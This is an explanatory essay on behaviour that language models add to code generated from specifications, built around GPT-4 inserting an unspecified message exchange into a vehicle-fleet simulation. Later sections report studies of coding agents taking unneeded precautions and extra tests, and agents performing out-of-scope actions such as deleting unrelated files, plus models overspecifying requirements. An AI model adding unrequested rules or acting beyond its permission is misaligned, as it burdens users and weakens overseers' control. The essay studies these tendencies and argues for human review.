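# Behaviour that language models add when generating code from specifications, and the case for human review

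## What a specification requires, forbids and leaves open

A specification describes what a program must do, using prose, diagrams, formal rules or some mixture of these. Programmers now routinely give specifications to large language models, which return working code. The code may fail to meet the specification, or it may meet every requirement and also do something more, such as sending a message or refusing a request. Added behaviour is anything the generated program does that the specification neither requires nor forbids. It can be harmful, make no difference or provide a safeguard that the specification's writer forgot.

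### From description to code

A language model reads the specification as text and generates the program a fragment at a time, with each fragment depending on all the text before it. The text can include diagrams written in a text notation. In *LLM as a Code Generator in Agile Model-Driven Development*, Sadik, Brulin and Olhofer (2024) converted diagrams from the Unified Modeling Language (UML), the standard graphical notation for software design, into PlantUML, a plain-text equivalent that fits into a prompt for GPT-4. Their class diagrams listed the components and their relations, while activity and state diagrams set out the order of work. They used the Object Constraint Language, a formal notation for conditions on the parts of a design, for rules that UML diagrams cannot show. For example, a vehicle's performance score must lie between 0 and 100, and a vehicle may accept a task only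 while idle. Separate schemas defined the content of messages between components. GPT-4 used these inputs to generate Java and Python code for a fleet of unmanned vehicles, and it added a message exchange.

Before language models, engineers who generated code from diagrams had to write and maintain a translator for each target language. Unlike a language model, such a translator applies a fixed set of written rules, so an engineer who finds something unexpected in its output can look for the rule that produced it.

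*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on programming with language models, orders specifications by how much they leave to guesswork. Prose leaves the most. Unit tests, which check chosen examples, leave less. Property-based tests leave less still, because they check a general rule against thousands of random inputs. For a sorting function, the rule might be that no element exceeds the one after it. Types can also express rules, such as allowing only positive numbers. Full formal specifications are the strictest, and a program can be proved correct against them. Most of this added strictness concerns whether the required result is right. A sorting function that also sent an email would pass the property-based test, and the type checker in most programming languages would accept it too.

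The word "agent" has three meanings in this field. A software agent is a program component that keeps its own state and works with other components by exchanging messages. It need not contain a language model. GPT-4 wrote the code for the software agents in the vehicle-fleet program, for example, but played no part in running them. An LLM agent is a program component that uses a language model to decide what to do while the program runs. A coding agent is a language model with tools for writing, running and editing code, often inside a command-line program or a code editor. If a coding agent writes a program made up of LLM agents, unexpected behaviour in that program may come from the code or from a decision a model made while the code was running.

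### Three sets of traces

Suppose a specification reads: "save(record) writes the record to the database and returns a confirmation; it must never delete another record." The usual unit for comparing a program's behaviour with this specification is the trace, the ordered record of events in one run. A normal run of save gives the trace ⟨call, write, confirm⟩.

STAIRS is a method for developing UML interactions, the diagrams that show which messages pass between components and in what order. *The Pragmatics of STAIRS* (Runde, Haugen and Stølen, 2007) divides the set H of all well-formed traces, those in which every message is sent before it is received, into three sets. Positive traces (P) are valid, meaning desired or at least acceptable, and negative traces (N) are invalid. The remaining traces, U = H \ (P ∪ N), are inconclusive because the specification does not classify them either way.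 For the save function, ⟨call, write, confirm⟩ belongs to P and ⟨call, write, delete another record, confirm⟩ belongs to N. The trace ⟨call, write, email, confirm⟩ belongs to U, so a program that produces it has added unspecified behaviour.

UML itself has this structure. In its 2013 draft of UML 2.5, OMG, the consortium that maintains the language, defined the meaning of an interaction as a pair of sets, the valid and the invalid traces, which together need not include every possible trace. OMG wrote of traces in neither set that "we cannot know whether they are valid or invalid".

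A positive trace is not necessarily required. Runde, Refsdal and Stølen, in *Relating Computer Systems to Sequence Diagrams*, give the example of a gambling machine. Their diagram lets the machine accept a dime or a quarter and then either announce a win and pay out a dollar or announce a loss. If the designer joins the two outcomes with alt, the ordinary operator for alternatives, the implementer may choose freely among the positive traces, so a machine complies even if it takes only dimes and always announces a loss. STAIRS therefore has another operator, xalt, for alternatives that must all be possible in the finished system. Harel and Maoz, in *Assert and Negate Revisited*, use a similar distinction between mandatory, possible and forbidden scenarios. P therefore contains a smaller set R of traces that the program must be able to produce.

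### Everything asked, and nothing else

Let T be the set of traces that a program can in fact produce. The program does everything asked if the required traces are all among them:

R ⊆ T

It does nothing else if every trace it can produce is one that the specification lists as acceptable:

T ⊆ P

A program can satisfy either inclusion and fail the other. If the diagram requires both winning and losing to be possible, a gambling machine on which nobody can win satisfies T ⊆ P but fails R ⊆ T. A save function that also sends an email on every hundredth call satisfies R ⊆ T but fails T ⊆ P.

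Runde and colleagues define the pair more generally, using specifications that contain groups of interchangeable traces. The stricter version of what they call general compliance requires a program to be able to produce at least one trace from each group, but does not limit what else it does. Limited compliance also requires each of the program's traces to belong to some group. General compliance reduces to R ⊆ T when every group holds a single trace, and the added requirement is T ⊆ P, where P is the union of the groups.

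The inclusions compare whole runs, so if the email goes out on every call, ⟨call, write, confirm⟩ never occurs and R ⊆ T is false, even though the function still saves. One can fix this by removing the events that the specification does not mention before testing R ⊆ T, and keeping them when testing T ⊆ P. The second test can only include events that are within the scope of the comparison. Runde and colleagues treat the participants drawn in a diagram as its primary scope, so a diagram with only a caller and a database leaves out a mail server.

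Testing also shows different things about the two inclusions. If R is finite, a tester who has seen each required trace once has established R ⊆ T. Clean runs alone cannot establish T ⊆ P, however many there are, because the next input may trigger the email. A single email is enough to refute it. Testers can rarely know every trace of a sizeable system, so Runde and colleagues include the verdicts "likely compliant" and "likely not compliant" for cases where the tester knows only some of the traces.

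### Open and closed readings

The emailing save function conforms to the specification on an open reading but violates it on a closed one. On an open reading, whatever the specification does not forbid is allowed, so a program conforms as long as it produces no negative trace (T ∩ N = ∅, or equivalently T ⊆ P ∪ U). On a closed reading, whatever the specification does not list is forbidden, so every trace the program produces must be positive (T ⊆ P).

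Both readings appear in the compliance definitions of Runde and colleagues. Under "basic compliance 1", a system may produce inconclusive traces freely. Under "basic compliance 3", it may produce only positive traces and must produce at least one. The open version is so permissive that a machine that takes only dimes complies with a diagram in which the gambling machine takes a quarter and replies "You lost". Runde and colleagues admit that this result may look surprising.

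The argument for the open reading is that specifications are unfinished for much of their lives. In the STAIRS tutorial, Runde and colleagues treat interactions as example runs, which designers later add to by moving inconclusive traces into the positive or the negative set, a step they call supplementing. Under their rules a negative trace stays negative, so a designer who had forbidden every unlisted trace at the outset could not add a forgotten requirement without contradicting the earlier document. The closed reading also requires a complete list, which is hard to write. According to *The Specification Spectrum*, a flawless formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. However, the open reading allows every addition that nobody thought to forbid, which is a serious weakness when the implementer is a language model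 and the specification's author cannot ask it beforehand what it will add.

Designers can mix the two. The UML operator assert closes the reading for one fragment of a diagram by making every trace outside the positive set negative. In the STAIRS tutorial's appointment-booking example, the system must send a message that there is no appointment after a client's final "no", and assert excludes anything else. After a "yes", the same diagram has one valid reply and one invalid reply and leaves the rest open. The operators refuse and veto forbid particular traces, much as a prose requirement can state what the program must not do.

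A proposal for aircraft certification offers a compromise between banning additions and accepting them. Holloway (2019) explains it in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA memorandum that is not official guidance. The proposal treats Correctness and Innocuity as separate properties, and a third property covers whether the specification itself is right. A product has Correctness if it does what its recorded intentions require under foreseeable operating conditions. It has Innocuity if any part that those intentions do not require "has no unacceptable impact". Holloway gives two reasons for not banning such parts outright: a manufacturer may want to reuse an existing component but need only a portion of it, and design decisions create requirements of their own that need a safety check. Somebody therefore has to examine an addition's effects before approving or rejecting it. In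 aviation, the standard for that examination is the safety assessment. The developers of a records system would have to choose another standard, which for the email would presumably depend on who receives the message and what it contains.

### Frame conditions

Formal specifications of single procedures have the same difficulty. They usually consist of a precondition, which must hold before the call, and a postcondition, which must hold after it. Let db be the set of stored records before a call to save r, and db′ the set afterwards. The postcondition r ∈ db′ requires r to be stored, but a function that saves r and deletes everything else also satisfies it. A frame condition requires that nothing else changes. Here it would be db′ \ {r} = db \ {r}, which means that the stored records other than r are the same before and after.

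Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter described the problem in 1993 in *"And nothing else changes"*. Their examples show specifications in this style becoming long and hard to change, above all in object-oriented programs where one specification inherits from another. They attribute this to the notation, which has no way to express that a procedure "changes nothing else (unless otherwise explicitly stated)". Specification writers must therefore write a clause for each thing that stays the same, and revisit the old procedures whenever they add a variable.

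A frame condition protects only the state it covers. The clause above still allows the email, because sending a message changes no stored record. To forbid the email, the author has to include the outbox in the specification and add out′ = out.

Suppose the model leaves out the email and instead makes the function check whether the caller has permission to write, which nobody requested. For an authorised caller the trace is ⟨call, check, write, confirm⟩, which violates the specification on a closed reading just as the email did. The frame conditions permit the check because it reads data without changing any. In a system with many users, most developers would want the check, and a program without it could have a security hole.

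An unauthorised caller is a harder case. The function refuses the call, giving ⟨call, check, refuse⟩. Nothing has changed, so the frame conditions hold, but the postcondition fails because db′ does not contain a new record r. The refusal breaks a requirement if the sentence about saving covers every call, but if its author had only legitimate callers in mind, the refusal is a useful addition that the sentence neither requires nor forbids. The formulas don't show which reading is correct, so someone has to find out what the author meant.

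### Omissions, bugs and invented calls

Generated code goes wrong in several other ways, and one program can show all of them at once.

| Kind | In the save function | Relation to the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Added behaviour | Saves the record and sends an email | Goes beyond it without breaking a stated prohibition |
| Omission | Returns a confirmation without writing the record | Lacks required behaviour |
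| Ordinary bug | Writes the record under the wrong key | Attempts required behaviour and gets it wrong |
| Invented library call | Calls a database function that does not exist | Usually crashes before the required behaviour is complete |

The fleet program had ordinary bugs in this sense. Sadik and colleagues counted an average of four per agent class, mostly missing library imports, and the code was fit to deploy once they had corrected these.

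Researchers often classify such faults as "hallucination". *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, a literature survey by Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), has separate classes for incomplete code, faulty logic, deviation from requirements, misuse of libraries and references to things that the code never defines. The class nearest to added behaviour is "code smell", which covers extraneous or unnecessary code that makes a program harder to maintain. The match is loose, because dead code, one of the survey's examples, never runs and so leaves no event in any trace, while a line that sends an email may be readable and run on every call.

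*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) reports a manual classification of 333 faulty samples from three models now long superseded: CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex. In 20.77% of the samples, the model misinterpreted the prompt. For example, when asked to convert a number to a string using a given alphabet, PanGu-Coder produced a function that returns the single character at that position. Another 15.27% missed a corner case. Codex's test for whether a host is the local machine, for instance, compared it with three fixed names and addresses but omitted the machine's own host name. Another class, hallucinated objects, covers code that uses an object that neither exists nor is defined. The researchers drew their sample only from programs that the CoderEval benchmark had flagged as buggy, so it could not have included a program that passed the benchmark's checks but also sent an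 unrequested email.

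## GPT-4 adds a message exchange to a vehicle-fleet program

In 2023, Sadik, Brulin and Olhofer of the Honda Research Institute Europe had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write a simulation of a fleet of unmanned vehicles. They wanted to know whether a language model could replace the hand-written translators that turn UML diagrams into code. They first described the program in a 2023 preprint, *Coding by Design*, and followed it with a conference version and an extended paper in 2024. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the case is now historical. But the specification was unusually detailed and GPT-4 added only two messages, so it is easy to see exactly where the program departs from the design.

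### The fleet and its specification

The simulation has four kinds of software agent. The operator agent represents a human who sends out a mission brief and later receives a report. Mission control turns the brief into a plan for the fleet. The fleet manager divides the plan into tasks for individual vehicles and collects their results. The vehicles carry out the tasks. The reported runs had three vehicles, one in the air, one on the ground and one on the water.

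GPT-4 received the UML diagrams as PlantUML text. In the class diagram, mission control can receive a mission brief, send a fleet plan, receive the fleet's performance and send the mission's performance. In the state diagram, the operator, mission control and the manager are each busy or free. A vehicle is unavailable when it has failed or is charging, and otherwise available. An available vehicle is unregistered while it configures itself and registered afterwards. A registered vehicle is controlled if it has a mission and uncontrolled if it has none.

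The rules in Object Constraint Language (OCL) limit performance scores, let only idle vehicles accept tasks, and require each agent to have a unique identifier. They also link each manager to a group of vehicles and change a vehicle's status to "Active" once it has received a task. The researchers also used OCL for code style. One rule, self.leadingSpaces.mod(spacePerIndent) = 0, requires the number of spaces at the start of a line to be a multiple of the indentation width.

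OCL is poorly suited to describing communication between agents, so the researchers added an ontology, a fixed vocabulary for messages, based on a standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA). Its six message schemas are mission brief, fleet plan, vehicle task, vehicle performance, fleet performance and mission performance. A mission brief, for instance, has an identifier, a description and a status. The ontology also records relations between agents, such as mission control having a fleet manager, and defines two actions, sending and receiving. Sadik and colleagues describe no constraint that limits the agents to these six kinds of message.

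GPT-4 used these inputs to generate a Java program for JADE and a Python program for PADE. Both are agent frameworks, software that starts the agents and delivers their messages.

### The specified and the observed order

The researchers recorded the Java version's messages with Sniffer, a JADE tool that displays the traffic between agents, and plotted the Python version's messages as a sequence diagram. They then compared both records with the order of work in the activity diagram.

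| Activity diagram | Recorded runs, Java and Python |
|---|---|
| Operator sends the mission brief to mission control | Same |
| No corresponding step | Mission control sends DiscoverUVs to the fleet manager |
| No corresponding step | Fleet manager returns UVList, a list of available vehicles |
| Mission control sends the fleet plan to the manager | Same, but only after receiving the list |
| Manager sends tasks to the available vehicles | Same |
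| Vehicles report their performance to the manager | Same |
| Manager sends the fleet's performance to mission control | Same |
| Mission control sends the mission's performance to the operator | Same |

The two versions differed in timing, but both contained the DiscoverUVs exchange ("UV" stands for unmanned vehicle). The ontology has no schema for either message in the exchange, so a check of message names against the six schemas would flag both messages. The description of the class diagram also lists no operation for sending or answering such a request.

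Apart from the two extra messages, the trace follows the specified order, so the program did what the researchers asked. The full trace violates the specification on a closed reading, which allows only the specified messages, but conforms on an open one, because the design doesn't forbid the exchange.

The activity diagram arguably leaves room for the added exchange, because it shows steps of work and was not meant to list every message. The step in which mission control turns the brief into a plan might include gathering the information the plan needs. This argument is weaker for the ontology, whose purpose was to set out what the agents communicate.

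### The authors' explanation

In the preprint, Sadik and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT had "enhanced the interaction" by adding the exchange, since mission control needed to know which vehicles were available before it could plan their work. They credited the addition to GPT-4's grasp of how agents interact and to the communication constraints in the prompt. The evidence that the constraints contributed is thin, because the ontology contains neither message and the researchers did not report whether the program they generated without the ontology also made the request.

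The descriptions of the result changed over time. According to the preprint's abstract, the code's behaviour "aligned perfectly" with the expected sequence diagram. In the conference version of *Coding by Design*, Sadik, Brulin and Olhofer changed this to say that the code had also added behaviours that improved the interaction. In the extended paper, Sadik and colleagues described both programs as showing "identical behavior" to the activity diagram, but in the same sentence reported that GPT-4 had added new behaviour to both. These statements are compatible only if "identical" refers to the required steps alone. In *Coding by Design*, a set of slides for an October workshop, Sadik (2024) called the exchange "missing behavior", which implies that the diagram had omitted it and GPT-4 had supplied it.

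Although the researchers were pleased with the addition, they called for "meticulous code review" in both the preprint and the conference version to keep generated code consistent with the design. Sadik's slides also describe human supervision as essential. Other additions from the period were harder to defend. In one test described in *Assessing GPT-4-Vision's Capabilities in UML-Based Code Generation* (2024), the model turned an ordinary class into an interface and added a relationship that was not in the diagram.

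### Is the exchange an improvement?

The Honda papers describe only a normal run, in which the list arrived and all three vehicles completed their tasks, so what follows is analysis.

The exchange can help mission control plan around unavailable vehicles. Suppose a brief calls for searching three areas while one of three vehicles is charging. A list of available vehicles lets mission control divide the work between the other two. Without it, mission control might plan for three vehicles and leave the manager with a task that no vehicle can take.

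The researchers identified a real need for this information, but the exchange that GPT-4 wrote is only one way to meet it. The case study builds on an earlier fleet design by Sadik, Bolder and Subasic (2023), in *A self-adaptive system of systems architecture to enable its ad-hoc scalability*. In that design, a vehicle sends a registration event to its manager after configuring itself. Once mission control accepts the registration, it can monitor the vehicle's status. With such a register, mission control would already have the information when the brief arrived. It could also write a general plan and leave the choice of vehicles to the manager, who in the activity diagram assigns tasks to whichever vehicles are available.

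The exchange also creates a new way for a mission to fail. Mission control waits for UVList before planning. If the reply gets lost, a program that simply waits will never produce a plan, and the operator will never receive a report. The specified order also has weak points, since a plan sent to a failed manager goes nowhere and the manager has to wait for the vehicles to finish, but it lets mission control plan as soon as the brief arrives. The state diagram would not help anyone notice a lost reply, because mission control counts as busy whether it is planning or waiting for the list.

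Programmers usually handle this with a timeout. Someone then has to decide what mission control does when the time runs out. It could repeat the request, use the last list it received or report an error to the operator, and the best choice depends on the mission. Someone also has to decide what it does with an empty list. The specification covers none of these cases because it does not include the exchange that creates them.

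A vehicle may also drop out after the manager has sent the list. If the list names all three vehicles and the ground vehicle's battery then runs low, mission control still plans for three, and the manager sends the ground vehicle a task it can't carry out. If the manager then waits for that vehicle's performance report, the mission stalls. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a condition is true when the program checks it but no longer true when the program relies on it.

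A register can also go out of date, but new events can correct it. In the recorded runs, by contrast, mission control requested the list only once. How much this matters depends on how quickly the fleet changes. In the earlier design's 20-minute simulation, one vehicle had registered after two minutes and eight had registered after 18, so a list made at two minutes would have missed seven of them.

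It is also unclear which vehicles belong on the list. In the state diagram, "available" includes vehicles already on a mission and vehicles still configuring themselves. If the manager returned every available vehicle, the list would include some that must turn down a task, because the OCL rule allows only idle vehicles to accept one. The activity diagram already had this ambiguity, but there it affected only the manager's choice of vehicles. With the added list, it also affects mission control's planning, and UVList has no schema to resolve it.

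The exchange may well have improved this simulation. To show that, the researchers would have had to define what the list contains and run the program with lost replies and failing vehicles.

### Why the complexity figures cannot show the addition

The researchers also measured the structure of the code, using cyclomatic complexity. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, introduced this metric to help programmers keep the parts of a program small enough to test and maintain. It treats a program as a graph. Each node is a block of code that runs straight through, and each edge is a possible move from one block to another. The complexity M is

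M = E − N + 2P

where E is the number of edges, N the number of nodes and P the number of separate graphs. For code built from ordinary branches and loops, M equals the number of conditions plus one. Code without any branch has a complexity of 1, and a single if-statement raises it to 2.

Sadik and colleagues compared a program generated with only the OCL rules to one generated with the OCL rules and the FIPA ontology. Agents in the first exchanged plain text strings, while those in the second exchanged structured messages that followed the schemas. The preprint gives these values:

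| Agent class | OCL only | OCL and ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 8 − 8 + 2 = 2 | 12 − 11 + 2 = 3 |
| Mission control | 15 − 13 + 2 = 4 | 22 − 19 + 2 = 5 |
| Fleet manager | 16 − 14 + 2 = 4 | 23 − 19 + 2 = 6 |
| Vehicle | 8 − 8 + 2 = 2 | 12 − 11 + 2 = 3 |
| Total | 12 | 17 |

The total rose by about 40 per cent. The researchers called this a slight increase, arguing that each class stayed in the low-risk range of 1 to 10. McCabe also suggested 10 as a reasonable upper limit for a single module. Both totals exceed 10, but that limit does not apply to them because they are sums over four classes.

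These figures indicate how hard the code may be to test, but they do not reveal the DiscoverUVs exchange. McCabe pointed out that inserting or deleting functional statements leaves the complexity unchanged, because it depends only on the structure of the decisions. A line that sends DiscoverUVs is a functional statement, so if GPT-4 inserts it into a block with no branches, the graph keeps the same number of nodes and edges. Likewise, the save function has the same complexity with or without a line that sends an email.

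Code that handles the reply might contain a new condition, such as a check that the incoming message is a UVList. That would raise M by one, but so would any condition that the specification requires. M is calculated from the code alone, so it cannot distinguish conditions the model added from those the specification requires. In the Honda figures, M rose by one even for the operator and vehicle classes, which take no part in the exchange.

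### Bugs, missing measurements and later criticism

The preprint mentions only a few bugs, and the average of four per agent class comes from the 2024 papers. The researchers said they were studying the code's completeness more than its correctness. A missing import, the most common bug, is hard to overlook because Java code without it does not compile, and Python code stops when it reaches the undefined name. The DiscoverUVs exchange did not stop the program from running, and the researchers found it by comparing the recorded messages with the activity diagram.

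The study covers one design and one language model. A language model can return different code each time it receives the same inputs, but Sadik and colleagues did not report generating the program repeatedly. Their result shows that GPT-4 could add an exchange that nobody had specified, but not how often it would do so.

The agreement between the Java and Python versions is limited evidence, because one model wrote both from the same design. If the researchers generated them in one conversation, GPT-4 also had the first version in its context while it wrote the second. To estimate how often GPT-4 adds unlisted messages, the researchers would have needed to generate the program many times separately and count the versions that contained them.

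Calamo, Mecella and Snoeck (2026) also criticised the evaluation in *Is there a future for models in the LLM era?*, a review of work that combines language models with UML. They objected that the extended paper measured only cyclomatic complexity and otherwise relied on manual checks of the code, without specific metrics. Their review lists no public code for the study, which makes the study hard to repeat.

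The criticism is fair about code quality, since "aligned" is a judgement from reading diagrams, without a score. Calamo and colleagues evaluated their own system of coding agents more measurably. They took eight projects with established UML models and ran tests based on the classes, associations and state changes in each model. When the agents worked from a text description and the model, their programs passed 1,050 of 1,090 tests. The Honda study has no comparable figure for required behaviour. However, its manual comparison revealed the added messages, and a program could pass tests of the kind Calamo and colleagues used whether or not it sent DiscoverUVs.

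## How a language model fills gaps in a specification

The fleet design does not specify how mission control determines which vehicles are available, and GPT-4 filled this gap by adding a request and a reply. Most specifications have gaps like this. For instance, the one-sentence specification of the save function does not cover what happens when the database is offline.

### From an open question to running code

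A program will behave in some way even in situations its specification doesn't cover. For example, a specification for a save function may leave out what should happen when the database is offline. The function could raise an error that may stop the caller, try again, or return a value that means failure. Even if the model writes no code for this case, the program's behaviour is still determined, because in languages such as Python and Java an unhandled error passes up to the caller.

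When different pieces of code would fit the specification, the model's choice depends on patterns from its training and the text it has received, including the surrounding code and any instructions. The code it chooses runs just as the required code does, and unless the model adds a comment, nothing in the program marks it as a guess.

A model has to make a choice to fill some gaps in a specification, while other gaps only leave room for it to add something. A class that stores student records must keep them in some data structure, so the model has to pick one if the specification doesn't. It doesn't have to make `save` send an email. The fleet program is somewhere between these cases, since mission control needed either the availability information or a way to plan without it.

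A coding agent could ask the user instead of guessing, but its instructions may discourage this. OpenAI's *gpt 5 for coding cheatsheet* includes a sample instruction telling the model not to ask the user to confirm its assumptions, but to adopt the most reasonable one, proceed, and document it for the user afterwards. This documentation gives a reviewer a list of guesses to check. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark built around incomplete client requirements, instructs its coding agent to "choose a reasonable implementation" where details are missing, but not to invent additional mandatory rules.

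The person who writes a specification may never see the other instructions a model receives with it. Anthropic explains in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that a user's prompt is only a small part of what the model receives. Much of the rest comes from project files, stored memory and the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. Anthropic also removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for its more advanced models. OpenAI writes in its *Codex Prompting Guide* that it tuned the prompt for its coding agent, Codex, towards several goals, including completeness and "bias for action". The same specification can therefore reach a model with quite different instructions, depending on the product and its version.

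### Evidence for each influence

Researchers can test how instructions and surrounding code influence a model by changing one detail and keeping everything else the same. In *ParanoiaEval*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 200 pairs of programming tasks to study unneeded precautions, such as extra checks, backups and repeated tests. One task in each pair contains a fact that makes a precaution unnecessary, such as that a version is final. In the other, the researchers removed or reversed that fact. They never worded the fact as an order, so the agent had to infer that the precaution was unnecessary. Across eight models, agents took the precaution in 48.4% of runs without the fact and 24.2% of runs with it.

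Context therefore has a large effect, but agents often took the precaution even when the fact was available to them. They responded most to limits in the user's instruction. When the instruction stated how much testing or reporting was enough, the share of runs that did more fell from 78.5% to 26.4%. When the project had already assigned the job elsewhere, such as to an automated system that runs the tests, the share barely changed, from 21.8% to 20.9%. Such facts were mostly in the project's files, not in the instruction. The two groups also involved different risks, so the location of the fact may not explain the whole difference.

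Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found a similar effect on the actions agents take while working. When the researchers removed a passage setting out what Claude Code was allowed to do, the share of runs with out-of-scope actions, such as deleting an unrelated file, rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. This supports the role of instructions, but it concerns agents' actions rather than what they add to generated programs.

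The role of training is harder to establish, because outside researchers cannot retrain a commercial model with one thing changed. One plausible explanation for the added behaviour is that training rewards thoroughness. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. If the score comes from tests, omitting a needed check can lower it, but adding an unneeded one usually doesn't, so training would tend to preserve extra checks.

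In an October 2025 post that Luo and colleagues cite, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions", the errors a program raises when something goes wrong. He suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause, though he did not know what the laboratories were doing. Luo and colleagues also suggest that models may carry thorough, self-checking habits past the point where they are useful. In their experiment, 92.7% of the runs with an unnecessary precaution still completed the task correctly, which fits this idea because a reward for correctness alone would rarely have discouraged the precaution. However, the experiment compared finished models, and testing the explanation directly would require training two copies of a model that differ only in the reward.

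Guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic describes parts of this tendency. OpenAI's cheatsheet describes GPT-5 as thorough by default when gathering context, and recommends telling it when to be less so. Anthropic's *claude 4 best practices* warns that Claude 4 models sometimes create new files for testing while working on code. Luo and colleagues also cite a section headed "Overeagerness" in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's reference for its current models. This guidance is good evidence that the behaviour occurs, but weak evidence about its cause.

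### How often the guesses are right

Many guesses match what the user wanted. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how many in *What Prompts Don't Say*, using 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Some requirements came from existing prompts, and GPT-4o generated others by listing possible failures and examining the mistakes of smaller models. The researchers kept only requirements that at least one of three human annotators considered important.

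Each prompt in the main experiment stated 10 of the 20 requirements, and the selection rotated from prompt to prompt, so the researchers could compare how often a model met a requirement when the prompt stated it and when it did not. They checked the outputs with scripts and with a language model, whose judgments agreed with human judgments 95.6% of the time.

Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. Yet in 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was highest for format requirements, at 70.7%; for example, models often opened with a summary without being told to. It was 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations, such as when a travel adviser should warn about bad weather. Handling an offline database in a save function is also a conditional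 requirement, which suggests that a program's unusual cases are among the harder gaps for models to guess.

Developers also seem to specify many requirements that models would meet anyway. When Yang and colleagues left out requirements from developers' existing prompts, the models still met 65.2% of them.

The models' success rate in meeting unstated requirements varied with the rest of the prompt, more than twice as much as it did for stated requirements. It also changed when the models were updated. Yang and colleagues compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. After an update, the success rate fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. For example, when the prompt did not ask for output that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version.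 A developer who relies on a model's default behaviour can therefore lose it after an update, even if the prompt stays the same.

Putting every requirement into one prompt can cause models to miss some of them. Models met stated requirements 98.7% of the time when each appeared alone. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, such as easy skimming and other rules on format. Models also missed requirements that had no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's rate of using analogies and examples, for instance, fell by 81.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute these losses to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

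These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are out of date, and none of the three main tasks involves generating code. An additional test, which did involve generating code, used a website-building prompt from the user community of Cursor, an AI code editor. With the original prompt of 431 tokens (the word fragments that models read), the results met 44.1% of the requirements. An automatic search for the most useful subset of requirements cut the prompt to 121 tokens, and the figure rose to 47.4%.

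The study also counts only requirements that somebody wanted. An output that met all 20 and added five unwanted features would get a perfect score, so the figures measure how well models fill gaps but not how often they add unwanted features.

### Two reasonable defaults that clash

A sensible guess can still fail if another part of the program relies on a different guess. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) studied this with 51 Python classes from an existing benchmark. Either a single agent wrote the whole class, or two agents each wrote half of the methods without seeing the other's work and a script joined the halves. One of the two was told to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries, which look up each item by a key. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Chacón Sartori removed detail from the specification in steps and recorded the share of tests that the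 finished class passed.

| Detail in the specification | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions only | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions, no data structures named | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Method signatures only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

One of the classes stores students and their course scores. The first agent, given only the signatures, created an empty list called scores. The second created a dictionary called scores and stored each score under a pair of keys, the student and the course. Either design can work, but in the joined class the second agent's code tried to store a score under a pair of keys in the first agent's list. Python stops with an error there because a list accepts only numbered positions. The joined class passed none of its 31 tests, while a version written by a single agent with the full specification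 passed 30.

The first agent also gave the method for adding a student two parameters instead of the three in the signature, so some tests would have failed even with matching data structures. Both agents filled smaller gaps too. The first returned an average of 0.0 for a student with no scores, although the full specification provides for returning no value. The second had to guess the pass mark and chose 60, which matched the description it had not seen. It also made the mark adjustable, which nobody had requested.

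Writing down the missing details solved most of the problem. Chacón Sartori gave another agent both halves and asked it to combine them. With signatures alone, the results passed 52.7% of tests, and adding a report of the conflicts did not improve this. With the full specification and no report, they passed 88.9%. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that long lists of requirements hurt, because their lists placed many separate requirements on one short piece of text, whereas the details here settled choices that the agents had to make anyway.

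Showing the agents existing code also helped, which is direct evidence that surrounding code guides defaults. A single agent passed 72.3% of tests on average when shown the class's constructor, the method that sets up its data, and 61.1% without it. Two agents shown the constructor passed 56.6%. Chacón Sartori concludes from the remaining gap of 15.7 points that the opposing instructions did not create the problem. This conclusion is too strong, because the two agents still had those instructions when they were shown the constructor. The experiment shows how much clashing defaults can lower the pass rate, but measuring how often they arise on their own would require testing a pair of agents without opposing instructions.

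Extra messages carry the same risk. The DiscoverUVs message worked because GPT-4 wrote both mission control and the fleet manager. If separate agents had written them from the same diagrams, the fleet manager might have had no code to answer the request.

### Additions in the specification itself

Developers also use language models to write specifications, and the models can add behaviour at that stage too. Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Trust at Your Own Peril*, asked models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and early Claude period to write parts of an early-stage requirements document for an unmanned ground vehicle that detects landmines, and compared the results with an expert's version. Engineers use such a document to set out what a system must achieve before they decide how.

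One of the three failures Topcu and colleagues describe is a "propensity to overspecify". For logistics, the expert required the vehicle to be available for use more than 80% of the time. The model required it to operate for at least 96 hours without new supplies, a figure with no basis in the prompt. For protecting troops, the expert set a minimum probability of detecting a mine. The model required the vehicle to prevent losses of soldiers, civilians and infrastructure from causes that included natural disasters and disease, which no test could verify. These examples come from a close reading of one project, so they can't reliably show how often models overspecify, and Topcu and colleagues note that newer models had replaced the ones they tested.

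An addition made at this stage is difficult to find later. Suppose a coding agent reads the 96-hour rule and makes the vehicle refuse any mission for which it has less than 96 hours of supplies. The refusal implements a stated requirement, so the program matches its specification even on a closed reading. To find the addition, a reviewer has to compare the specification with the customer's original request.

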